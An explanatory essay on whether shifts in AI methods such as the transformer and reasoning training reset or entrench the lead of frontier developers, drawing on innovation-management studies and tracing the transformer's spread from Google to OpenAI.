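# Whether paradigm shifts reset AI leadership or entrench incumbent developers

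## What a lead in AI is and what a paradigm shift could do to it

Leadership in AI here means having the most capable models, rather than the most users or revenue. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead in this sense, and a larger group of laboratories, many of them Chinese, follows some distance behind. Most of the time they all use roughly the same methods and compete on scale and execution, but occasionally the method itself changes. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. A change like this might remove the leading developer's advantage or add to it.

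### How developers build a frontier model

A developer starts with an architecture, which specifies the calculations the model performs on its input and their order. The architecture does nothing useful until training sets the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that store its abilities, in two stages.

In pretraining, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more likely. Developers track this stage by its loss, also expressed as perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, dates the era of pretraining to 2018–2023 and attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining.

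The second stage, post-training, now relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Two OpenAI models that Lorica (2026) compares in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* show how much post-training can add. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

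Developers compete for compute, researchers and data. Compute means the chips and data centres that train, test and run models, and the final training run accounts for only part of its cost. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the company reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and used those not needed for the training run largely to develop the ideas behind the model. AI laboratories spend most of their compute budgets on such experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI. Researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. Data means text for pretraining and, for reinforcement learning, many tasks whose answers a computer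 can check.

### Three ways of being ahead

A lead is the number of months between one developer reaching a capability level and another reaching it. For the developer behind, the same interval is a lag. Amodei, who had a stake in the answer as the head of a rival company, estimated a lag when he judged DeepSeek-V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. A capability gap is the difference between two developers' capability on some scale at one date. A resource gap is a difference in inputs. For example, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

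People often use the three measures of a lead interchangeably, but they can move in opposite directions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a period in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Capability runs on an index from 0 (AI can automate machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI surpasses human scientists in every field). The leader takes 15 months to cover the first half of the index and three months to cover the second. The follower starts six months behind. If it has halved its lag by month 18, it is only three months behind, but the capability gap has widened to half the index, because the leader is at 1 and the follower is at 0.5.

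| | Month 0 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's index | 0 | 1 |
| Follower's index | −0.058 | 0.5 |
| Lag | 6 months | 3 months |
| Capability gap | 0.058 | 0.5 |
| Leader's average speed over the lag | about 0.01 a month | about 0.17 a month |

The follower is half as many months behind the leader as before, but more than eight times as far behind in capability. The capability gap equals the lag multiplied by the leader's average speed during those months, and that speed rose about seventeenfold. These numbers describe a scenario and are not Gan's estimates.

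Something similar may already be happening. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted a trend to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. On the new trend, a developer six months behind trails by 0.078, more than three times the gap for a developer twelve months behind on the old trend. The break in the trend is uncertain, because OpenAI measured loss on a small held-out sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

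The size of a capability gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. GPT-4o and o3 are level on pretraining loss but 22 points apart on the capability score. Tests with a ceiling compress gaps at the top. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, faulty questions make it impossible to score much above 93% honestly, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, a difference that understates two years of progress. A lag has the advantage of staying the same when the scale is stretched or compressed, provided the levels stay in the same order and remain distinguishable.

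Who leads still depends on which ability one measures. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), Raman, Fang and Chen studied rankings in which users choose between models' answers. They found an increasingly crowded frontier, with developers catching up fastest in the categories where they trailed but keeping particular strengths. One developer can therefore lead in coding while lagging in something else. Dating capabilities by public release also misses whatever a developer is holding back. Anthropic's own charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well above its best public model, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

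Resource gaps are easier to estimate, but they do not translate directly into gaps in capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic had significantly less. Anthropic nevertheless kept producing models that advanced the frontier. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He credited better algorithms for much of the recent gain, but called compute an important foundation of AI research. The resource gap is also changing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares Anthropic's fourfold annual growth in compute spending with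 threefold growth at OpenAI.

A resource gap does affect how quickly a follower could catch up if the leader stalled. Gan calls this catch-up time and separates it from the lag. In the baseline scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to reach a leader that has stopped advancing, because most of the follower's early progress comes from absorbing the leader's methods, and there is less to absorb as the gap narrows. With the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader, the follower needs 4.4 months. A leader whose method no longer improves would be in much the same position as Gan's halted leader, so two followers with the same lag but different compute might pose very different threats to it.

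### When an improvement becomes a paradigm shift

Amodei's essay describes three kinds of progress in AI. The first is scaling, where a developer spends more on the same recipe and gets a better model. The second is "shifting the curve", where a new idea lets developers reach the same performance for less money. For example, if a model costing $10 million can do 40% of a set of coding tasks, an idea that doubles efficiency achieves the same 40% for $5 million. This efficiency factor is usually called the compute-equivalent gain. According to Amodei, frontier companies regularly find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times, and they spend the savings on stronger models. The third kind is a paradigm shift, where developers change what they scale or add a new type of scaling. The essay's example is the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024, after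 several years in which developers had mainly scaled pretraining.

A paradigm shift is a change in architecture or training method that alters which inputs and skills determine progress. A tenfold efficiency gain is not a paradigm shift if the same teams keep doing the same work with the same kind of data, but a smaller initial gain may be one if developers now need something they had little use for before, such as thousands of automatically graded tasks.

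The boundary is disputed, even for the reasoning models that Amodei uses as the example. A Chinese AI engineer's reply to the essay, which Geopolitechs published as *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, groups step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning from human feedback with ordinary engineering techniques for getting more out of existing tools. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many methods of modern AI are mostly ways of using an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, reasoning training is a better way of using that same intelligence.

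OpenAI's loss figures suggest that the move to post-training and reasoning was a paradigm shift, though an incomplete one. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining, so OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. But reasoning models still start from a pretrained model, and pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. Because the new method added to the old one rather than replacing it, an incumbent (a developer at or near the frontier when a shift begins) could still use most of what it knew.

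### Four possible outcomes

Suppose developer A leads, B is another incumbent three months behind, and C is a small laboratory a year behind when a new method arrives.

- Replacement: C, or an entrant founded around the time of the shift, masters the method first and passes both incumbents.
- Reshuffling: B overtakes A, but C is still well behind. The same companies occupy the frontier in a different order.
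- Entrenchment: A gets more from the method than anyone else, and its lead over B grows from three months to, say, eight.
- Parallel adoption: everyone takes up the method at about the same pace, and the order and the lags stay as they were.

Reshuffling causes the most confusion in arguments about this subject because it is a reset for A but looks like entrenchment to C. Under parallel adoption, if the method speeds everyone up, C is still twelve months behind, but twelve months now amount to a larger capability gap.

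Whether a shift appears to reset or entrench leadership can also depend on when one looks. Amodei described early 2025 as a "crossover point", at which several companies could build good reasoning models because all of them were still spending little on the new stage of training. Raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and any serious laboratory with a strong pretrained model could afford it. Amodei expected this to end quickly as spending rose into the hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. On that account, a shift first narrows the gaps between developers, which then widen again according to how much compute each has. An observer would see a reset after six months but might see entrenchment after three years.

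### The case for a reset and the case for entrenchment

The argument for a reset is that much of an incumbent's advantage is know-how about one particular method, which a different method makes worthless. (Scholars of innovation call such a change competence-destroying.) Past success may even be a handicap. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner’s Curse* describes how Microsoft and Nokia, which dominated personal computers and mobile phones, assumed that their dominance would carry over to smartphones. But touchscreens and simpler software had made the new devices nothing like PCs, and "Everyone had to start from scratch". Both companies lost despite having plenty of money. Samsung, another established phone maker, did well because it copied the iPhone quickly and unashamedly. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because smartphone companies competed over sales and software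 ecosystems, and a developer with the best AI model does not need an app store full of other people's programs to stay ahead in capability.

The argument for entrenchment is that the developers with the most resources gain the most from a new method. Testing an idea takes compute, and the richest laboratories have the most compute for experiments and can pay for the best researchers. Some methods are also scale-dependent, meaning that they give larger gains in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design that improves efficiency by only 1.1 times in a small training run might improve it by 4 times in one a hundred thousand times larger. Such a method would widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if it were published for everyone to use. Epoch AI adds that modern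 transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which it counts among the compute-rich.

Three inventions are a small sample, and Epoch AI concedes that discovering them may not have required much compute. It also notes that a lab with little compute has reason to gamble on risky ideas that would save a lot of it, while a lab planning an enormous training run has more to lose if a gamble fails.

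Much of the disagreement is about which of an incumbent's assets remain useful after a change of method. Its know-how may not, but its chips mostly do, since a data centre built to train one kind of network can usually train another. The incumbent can also use its money to hire people who understand the new approach. A shift would therefore unseat a compute-rich leader only if the new method ran badly on the leader's hardware, if it needed so little compute in its early stages that having more hardly mattered, or if the leader was unwilling to switch.

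## When a new technology makes incumbents' skills obsolete

Management scholars had studied the fate of incumbents in other industries for decades before the question came up in AI, and most of them now use terms that Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson introduced in 1986. They called an advance a discontinuity if no amount of extra scale or refinement could make the older technology competitive with it. A competence-destroying discontinuity requires new skills to develop and make the product, so much of what established firms know loses its value, as when quartz watches made the skills of mechanical watchmakers irrelevant. A competence-enhancing discontinuity builds on what established firms already know. The turbofan, for instance, was a large advance that relied on earlier experience with jet engines.

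Tushman and Anderson identified discontinuities by looking for sharp improvements in what buyers got for their money. They found eight in a combined 165 years of airline, cement and minicomputer history, according to Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005). New entrants generally introduced the competence-destroying ones, while the competence-enhancing ones tended to strengthen the leading firms. The data supported the theory. However, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, AcaWiki's summary of the article, notes that airlines had no competence-destroying cases, so the evidence for that half of the theory came only from cement and minicomputers.

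Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, pooled these cases with others from earlier research, for a total of 46 discontinuities. Firms from outside the industry introduced 23 of the 29 competence-destroying discontinuities, and established firms introduced four. Established firms introduced ten of the 17 competence-enhancing ones, and outsiders four. (The origin of the rest was unclear.) Outsiders were also more likely to introduce an innovation when the product was assembled from parts, such as a television, or when the innovation enlarged the market. Where all three conditions held, outsiders introduced every case of known origin, and where none held, established firms did. Utterback doubted that a larger and more representative sample would show such a perfect split.

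Incumbents still produced 12 to 14 of the 46 radical innovations (Utterback's totals are inconsistent). Researchers also classified each change after they knew what had happened to the industry, so they may have judged a firm's skills obsolete because the firm lost, a problem that adding more cases would not fix.

A company can also introduce a technology without going on to lead in it. Engineers at the American electronics company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such radios, using technology licensed from RCA, and RCA never caught up. In a later study of cement, glass and minicomputers, Anderson and Tushman found that the original form of a breakthrough never became the industry's standard design. Inventing the next AI method might therefore give a developer only a temporary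 advantage.

### Knowing the parts but not how they fit together

A leading firm can fail even when nearly all of its technical knowledge is still valid. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish component knowledge, which concerns a product's individual parts, from architectural knowledge, which concerns how the parts affect one another. ("Architecture" here means the arrangement of any product's parts, not the design of a neural network.) For a maker of ceiling fans, central air conditioning would be a radical innovation because it requires compressors and refrigerants. Henderson and Clark would call a portable fan an architectural innovation because its blade, motor and controls are much the same as a ceiling fan's but interact differently once the fan is small and stands in the room.

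Their evidence comes from makers of photolithographic aligners, chipmaking machines that shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. They gathered sales and research costs for every product-development project between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four architectural innovations, and a new entrant took the lead each time. Perkin-Elmer had 78% of sales of scanning aligners but only 10% of sales of the first-generation "steppers" that followed. GCA led that generation with 55% but had only 12% of sales in the second, where Nikon had 70%. The second-generation figures are early, because those steppers were still new in 1986.

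In nearly every case, the leaders invested heavily in the new machines and got little for it. Kasper Instruments, for example, supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. In 1973 it added a proximity mode, which holds the mask slightly above the wafer so that neither gets damaged. In this mode the sharpness of the image depended on the mechanism that sets the gap, which had hardly mattered in a contact aligner, but Kasper modified it only slightly. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their wafer processing, because those had usually caused the trouble with contact aligners. Canon then introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria they used for their own machines and concluded that it was a copy. Kasper left the industry in 1981, though Henderson and Clark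 add that manufacturing problems and rapid changes of management contributed.

This happens because companies organise themselves around the product they already make. GCA's engineers worked in departments divided by component, so few were responsible for the interactions between components that Nikon had improved. This arrangement saves time while a design is stable, because nobody has to reopen settled questions. An AI laboratory with separate teams for pretraining and reinforcement learning could have the same difficulty if a new method depended on how the two stages affect each other.

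Some technology companies that do not lead in AI models may show this blindness. Stratechery noted in 2025 that Apple and Amazon were making nearly the same argument, that models would become commodities and that private data and the company's own chips would matter more. This prediction suited each company's existing business suspiciously well. It could still be right, but Kasper's engineers also had sensible reasons, drawn from long experience, for beliefs that proved wrong.

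### Assets that outlast the skills

Some firms survive the loss of their skills because they own something else that the new technology needs. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990. *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008) describes the industry's three transitions in that period, first to analog phototypesetters, then to machines using cathode-ray tubes, and then to laser imagesetters. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2014) reports that established firms invested at least as much as new entrants in each new generation, but their machines performed worse. The incumbents were protected by their specialised complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs to profit from an invention besides the invention itself.

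Fonts are an example of how such an asset lasts, since a better way of putting letters on a page does not make the letters obsolete. In an interview with the UCSB College of Engineering, Tripsas recalled a start-up whose founders had left the research centre Xerox PARC and wanted real typographic fonts for their system. They licensed them from Mergenthaler Linotype, some of whose fonts dated from the 1800s.

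Rothaermel and Hill tested the idea on four industries between 1972 and 1997. They judged that all four had gone through a competence-destroying change, but the industries differed in whether selling the new product required generic or specialised assets. Any firm can buy or hire generic assets on the open market, while specialised assets, such as a telephone network, take years to build. For each industry, they looked for the date when the trend in incumbents' profitability changed, after allowing for seasons, economic growth and industry concentration.

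| Industry | New technology | Assets needed to sell it | Date of change | Incumbents' profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Personal computer | Generic | 1983 | Declined |
| Steel | Electric arc furnace | Generic | 1981 | Declined |
| Pharmaceuticals | Biotechnology | Specialised | 1985 or 1986 | Improved |
| Telecommunications | Wireless telephony | Specialised | 1985 or 1988 | Improved |

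(Where there are two dates, they come from two measures of profit.)

By one estimate, a drug scientist who moved from traditional chemical screening to genetic engineering found more than 80% of the relevant skills obsolete. But the new drugs still had to go through clinical trials, and the same sales forces still promoted them to doctors. Biotechnology firms therefore needed partners, and drug companies formed an average of 78 alliances a year after the change, compared with five for the computer companies. By the end of the period, incumbents were selling seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs, none of which they had developed.

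Four industries, two on each side, are a small sample, and the results may have other causes. A regulatory decision broke up AT&T in 1984, shortly before telecommunications profits improved, and drug companies may have earned more from conventional medicines.

The larger difficulty in applying both studies to AI leadership is that they measure commercial success. The typesetter firms survived with inferior machines, and the drug companies prospered by selling other people's inventions. An AI developer with loyal customers might likewise keep its revenue after a rival built a better model, but it would no longer lead in capability.

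Unlike these assets, compute helps a developer invent and train its next model as well as sell its current one, so it could protect a technical lead in a way that a sales force could not. But compute is closer to a generic asset than a specialised one, since a rival with enough money can buy or rent chips. Existing data centres would therefore protect an incumbent mainly when chips are scarce or challengers cannot raise the money. Rothaermel and Hill found some evidence that cash helps incumbents more when the assets are generic, perhaps because incumbents can buy the new firms outright. The finding held for one measure of profit but failed the stricter tests on the other.

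### Losing an old skill and gaining a new one

Obsolete skills matter less if everyone can learn the new ones. Sosa (2011), in *From old competence destruction to new competence access*, isolated the effect of access to new skills by comparing two changes in the market for cancer drugs. Both replaced chemotherapy with targeted drugs, one using small molecules and the other large molecules, and both made existing skills equally obsolete. Incumbents had access to every new capability they needed for the small-molecule drugs, and they did not fall behind entrants in research and development. For the large-molecule drugs, incumbents and many entrants lacked access to one capability, and incumbents fell behind only the entrants that owned it.

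Sosa's comparison is the most useful of these studies for AI because it measures research performance rather than profits and holds the market constant, but it covers only one pair of cases. If its findings generalise, the effect of a new AI method on incumbents depends on whether they can acquire the new skills by hiring or learning, as well as on whether the method makes their old expertise worthless.

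### Christensen's explanation

Clayton Christensen, who studied disk-drive makers, argued that skills hardly matter, because incumbents have enough money and technical ability but spend both on what their existing customers want. Utterback contrasts thin-film heads with smaller drives. IBM spent $300 million on thin-film heads and Digital Equipment Corporation spent $200 million. The heads were a difficult improvement to an existing product, and most new entrants failed at it. A smaller drive cost only a few million dollars to develop and used established components, but small drives were slower and more expensive at first, and the incumbents' customers did not need them. New firms developed the small drives, which made it possible to put a hard disk in a desktop computer, and the leaders lost their position.

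The theory is hard to apply in advance. Danneels asks whether a technology is disruptive in itself or only for particular companies. Christensen, for example, regarded the internet as disruptive to department stores but helpful to catalogue retailers. It is also unclear when a technology becomes disruptive. A firm's existing business does not always hold it back. Wu and colleagues cite King and Tucci's *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, which gives evidence that experience in earlier market segments made firms more likely to enter new, related ones.

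An incumbent's existing business can also distort its investment in a new technology without reducing it. By 1989 Polaroid was devoting 42% of its research spending to digital imaging, but it wanted a camera that printed on its own instant film. The cash-register maker NCR bought an early computer company and had it replace binary with decimal arithmetic, partly because, as one engineer recalled, "when you talked about a binary machine, you scared our salesmen". Wu and colleagues argue that such choices can be rational, since a firm may earn more from a less promising technology that suits its existing assets. Spending on a new technology is therefore weak evidence that an incumbent is really pursuing it.

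One could tell the two explanations apart in AI by dividing an incumbent's lag into the months before it committed serious compute and staff to a method and the months it then needed to match the leader. If attention to existing customers caused the lag, most of the delay should come before the commitment. If obsolete skills caused it, the incumbent should start early and still produce a worse model, like the typesetter firms. It also matters who wanted the new product. The chip makers who bought Canon's and Nikon's aligners were the same kind of customer that Kasper and GCA already served, so attention to existing customers explains little of what happened there, though it explains much more about disk drives.

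### Four questions to ask about an AI method

These studies suggest a test with four questions:

1. Which skills become useless, including knowledge of how the stages of training fit together?
2. Which assets keep their value, and can a rival buy them?
3. Who can acquire the new skill?
4. How quickly can they do it?

The table applies the test to three past changes and to a hypothetical method that needs little compute. The answers are what one would expect from each method's nature.

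| Method | Skills that lose value | Assets that keep their value | Who can acquire the skill | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Expertise in recurrent networks, the earlier design for language, because the transformer does without them | Chips and text, because the new design still learns from large amounts of data | Any capable machine-learning team, because Google's researchers published the design | Quickly, because a team can test a small version cheaply |
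| Scaling of language models | Skill in building a separate model for each task, because one large model can do many | Data centres and cash, because each larger training run needs more of both | Teams with large budgets, because the main obstacle is running thousands of chips together | Slowly, because a rival has to raise money and obtain chips before training starts |
| Reasoning training | Few, because a reasoning model starts from a pretrained one | Strong pretrained models, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to build on | Developers with a good pretrained model, because they can add tasks that a computer checks | Quickly at first, because early runs are cheap, then more slowly as spending rises |
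| Hypothetical method needing little compute | Skill in managing enormous training runs, because small ones would be enough | Customers and the chips that serve them, because people would still use the models | Anyone who understands the idea, because money would no longer keep small laboratories out | Within weeks if the idea leaks, but much later if the inventor keeps it secret |

The transformer made one kind of expertise obsolete, but the replacement was available to everyone, as with Sosa's small-molecule drugs. On this reasoning, it should have given Google little lasting protection but not put it at a disadvantage. Scaling should have favoured whoever could raise the most money, whether an incumbent or an entrant. Reasoning training is the most competence-enhancing of the four, and should have kept leadership among developers that already had strong pretrained models, though their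 ranking might change.

Only the hypothetical low-compute method would threaten the main asset of the leading laboratories. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) propose that incumbents tend to cooperate with one another when a change threatens their complementary assets in this way, but the paper does not test this theory. Even with such a method, a small laboratory would not necessarily catch up with a large one, which could run hundreds of experiments at once to improve the method.

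Researchers disagree about how early anyone can use the test. Tushman and Anderson held that people recognise discontinuities only in retrospect. Rothaermel and Hill are more optimistic about technologies that already exist. They argue that when the recombinant DNA breakthrough was published in 1973, an observer might have predicted that it would change how companies discovered drugs but not how they sold and marketed them. This took at least a decade to become obvious, and in the meantime many biotechnology firms failed to become complete drug companies. For AI, the equivalent would be to ask the four questions when a method is published and expect some of the answers to be wrong.

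### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI developers have more in common with one another than Kasper had with Canon. They use similar chips and software, read many of the same papers and hire one another's researchers. Incumbents should therefore acquire new skills more easily than the firms in these studies did, and inventors should have more trouble keeping skills to themselves. But if Henderson and Clark are right, some of the important knowledge lies in how teams communicate and which problems they notice, and a few recruits from a rival cannot bring all of that.

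Paradigm shifts in AI have also come faster. Eight discontinuities in 165 industry-years is about one every 20 years, and research that Utterback cites found that a new technology typically took five to fourteen years after its introduction to overtake the old one in sales. In AI, only seven years passed between the publication of the transformer and o1-preview, with the scaling of language models in between. Many of the people who worked through one change are still there for the next, and habits have less time to become fixed. This ought to help incumbents adapt, but the aligner industry suggests it may not be enough. Its four changes all came between 1973 and 1986, and the leader lost its position each time.

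## How the transformer spread from Google to its rivals

Google, an incumbent, invented the transformer but lost the lead in using it. Its researchers had the design and working code in June 2017. When OpenAI released ChatGPT just over five years later, Google had no comparable product on the market. By late 2026 Google was back among the top three developers.

### What the 2017 paper changed

Before 2017, the standard neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. Each hidden state is calculated from the previous one, so the network can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. This leaves much of a graphics chip (GPU) idle, because GPUs get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once. Processing several texts at the same time helps, but memory limits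 how many long texts fit on the chip. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) called sequential computation the fundamental constraint that earlier improvements had not removed.

Many recurrent networks already used attention, a way of drawing information directly from distant words, as an addition. The transformer dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then applies this formula:

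Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The product QKᵀ scores every word's query against every word's key. The softmax function turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for that word is the weighted average of all the values. The number dₖ is the length of each key, which was 64 in the paper. Suppose a word's raw scores against three words are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by √64 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Without the division, the first word would get 99.97% of the weight, leaving almost no training signal for adjusting the others.

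The full design runs eight of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel so that different heads can pick up different relationships between words. It also adds a signal for each word's position, because the formula ignores word order. In the half of the network that writes the output, a mask hides later words.

The attention formula lets a transformer compute the result for each word without waiting for the results for other words. During training the whole text is already known, so a chip can process every position together in a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very efficiently. The advantage is mostly in training, because a transformer still writes one token at a time. "Attention Is All You Need" lists making generation less sequential among its goals. Attention also becomes less efficient on long texts, since the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's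 length. By the paper's formulas, ignoring constant factors, an attention layer of width 512 needs about a tenth of the operations of a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about 20 times as many for a 10,000-word document.

The largest model trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. It scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system, and used less compute. The paper compares the transformer with five earlier designs: two from Google, one from its sister company DeepMind, one from Facebook and one from the Chinese company Baidu. Google had therefore made its own best translation systems obsolete, as well as its rivals'.

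### From the transformer to GPT-3

The method was easy to copy. The paper came with its training code, and its smaller model needed only 12 hours of training on the same eight GPUs. OpenAI already had a use for it. In April 2017 it had described a recurrent network that spent a month learning to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and in doing so learned to tell whether a review was favourable. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, recalled in a 2023 interview that the company saw the transformer's advantage the day after the paper appeared and switched to it right away.

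| Date | Model | What it took from the paper | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT (OpenAI) | The decoder, the half that writes text | Pretraining on about 7,000 unpublished books, then further training on each task |
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | The encoder, the half that reads text | Pretraining by filling in hidden words, using the words on both sides |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | The decoder, with small changes | 1.5 billion parameters and text from 8 million web pages; some ability at tasks without further training |
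| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Much the same decoder | 175 billion parameters; ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt |

The 2017 models had learned from pairs of translated sentences, which are scarce, while the first stage of GPT's training needed only plain text, which is far more plentiful. OpenAI was still building on Google's work. In January 2018, Google researchers including Shazeer had shown that the decoder could work alone by using it to write Wikipedia-style articles.

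Google retook the lead within four months with BERT. It built one version the same size as GPT for comparison, and that version averaged 79.6 on a set of language tests to GPT's 75.1, though it had also trained on more text. The larger version scored higher still. But BERT was trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, so it was badly suited to writing, where the later words do not exist yet.

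Google still led on the tests researchers were using when GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020. On SuperGLUE, a collection of difficult language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a few examples in its prompt, while Google's T5 scored about 89 after further training for those tasks. The scores didn't reflect GPT-3's important advance, which was that one model could attempt almost any task without retraining.

Training GPT-3 took about 14,000 times as much compute as training the largest transformer in the 2017 paper. Anyone with eight GPUs could reproduce the original result, but by 2020 the design was only a small part of what a rival needed.

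### Where the eight authors went

All eight authors eventually left Google. The table shows what each contributed, according to a note in the paper, and their later careers. VentureBeat listed several of those careers when seven of the authors appeared together at an Nvidia conference.

| Author | Part in the paper | Left Google | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Built the first transformers with Vaswani | 2017 | Co-founded NEAR Protocol, a blockchain company |
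| Aidan Gomez | Helped write the code library the team released | 2019 | Co-founded Cohere |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Helped write the same library | 2021 | OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrence with attention | 2021 | Co-founded Inceptive, a biotechnology company |
| Ashish Vaswani | Built the first transformers with Polosukhin | 2021 | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
| Niki Parmar | Built and tested many variants | 2021 | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
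| Noam Shazeer | Proposed the scaled formula and multiple heads | 2021 and 2026 | Co-founded Character.AI; back to Google in 2024; OpenAI in 2026 |
| Llion Jones | Wrote the first codebase | 2023 | Co-founded Sakana AI |

These departures came too late to explain how OpenAI got ahead. Kaiser, the first of the eight to join OpenAI, arrived the year after GPT-3, so the company had built its first three GPT models from the paper and the code, without any of the transformer's inventors. None of the companies the inventors founded has led in general capability. Nvidia has since hired the team behind Essential AI, including Vaswani, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

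Shazeer is the only one who returned to Google. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and part of the team. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's family of models, but left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later. Moyo (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company's earliest days and wrote "Only took 10 years". Shazeer's job at OpenAI is to improve the transformer, which Shazeer co-invented, and to look for new architectures that could replace it.

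### Why Google did not keep the lead

Open publication explains how rivals caught up with Google, but not why some overtook it, since Google could use its own idea as freely as anyone. Keeping the transformer secret might have preserved Google's head start, though probably not for long, because others were working on the same problem. Vaswani and colleagues cite designs from Facebook and DeepMind that had already replaced recurrence with convolution to process words in parallel.

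Google also had little reason at the time to keep the design secret. According to a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2023), the idea came out of a lunchtime conversation and about five months of experiments, and the researchers did not realise how important it was. The transformer paper supports this account, as it reports tests on translation and grammatical parsing, and its plans for future work mention images, audio and video but not a general model trained on plain text.

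The best-documented explanation is Google's caution about releasing products. In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot built on the transformer, but said it was not releasing even a research demonstration because safety and bias were difficult to deal with. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a second-hand account from a Chinese technology site, reports that Shazeer expected chatbots to replace search and create trillions of dollars in value, and that he left in 2021 because Google would not release Meena. Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively.

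The worry had some basis. The Chinese journalist 龙 reports in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父* that Character.AI, the company Shazeer left Google to build, agreed in 2026 to settle several lawsuits from families who linked its chatbots to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. But caution better explains a missing product than a weaker model, since a company can have the best model in the world without releasing it. Caution could have reduced Google's capability only indirectly, by driving out researchers such as Shazeer and by letting OpenAI be the first to learn from millions of users.

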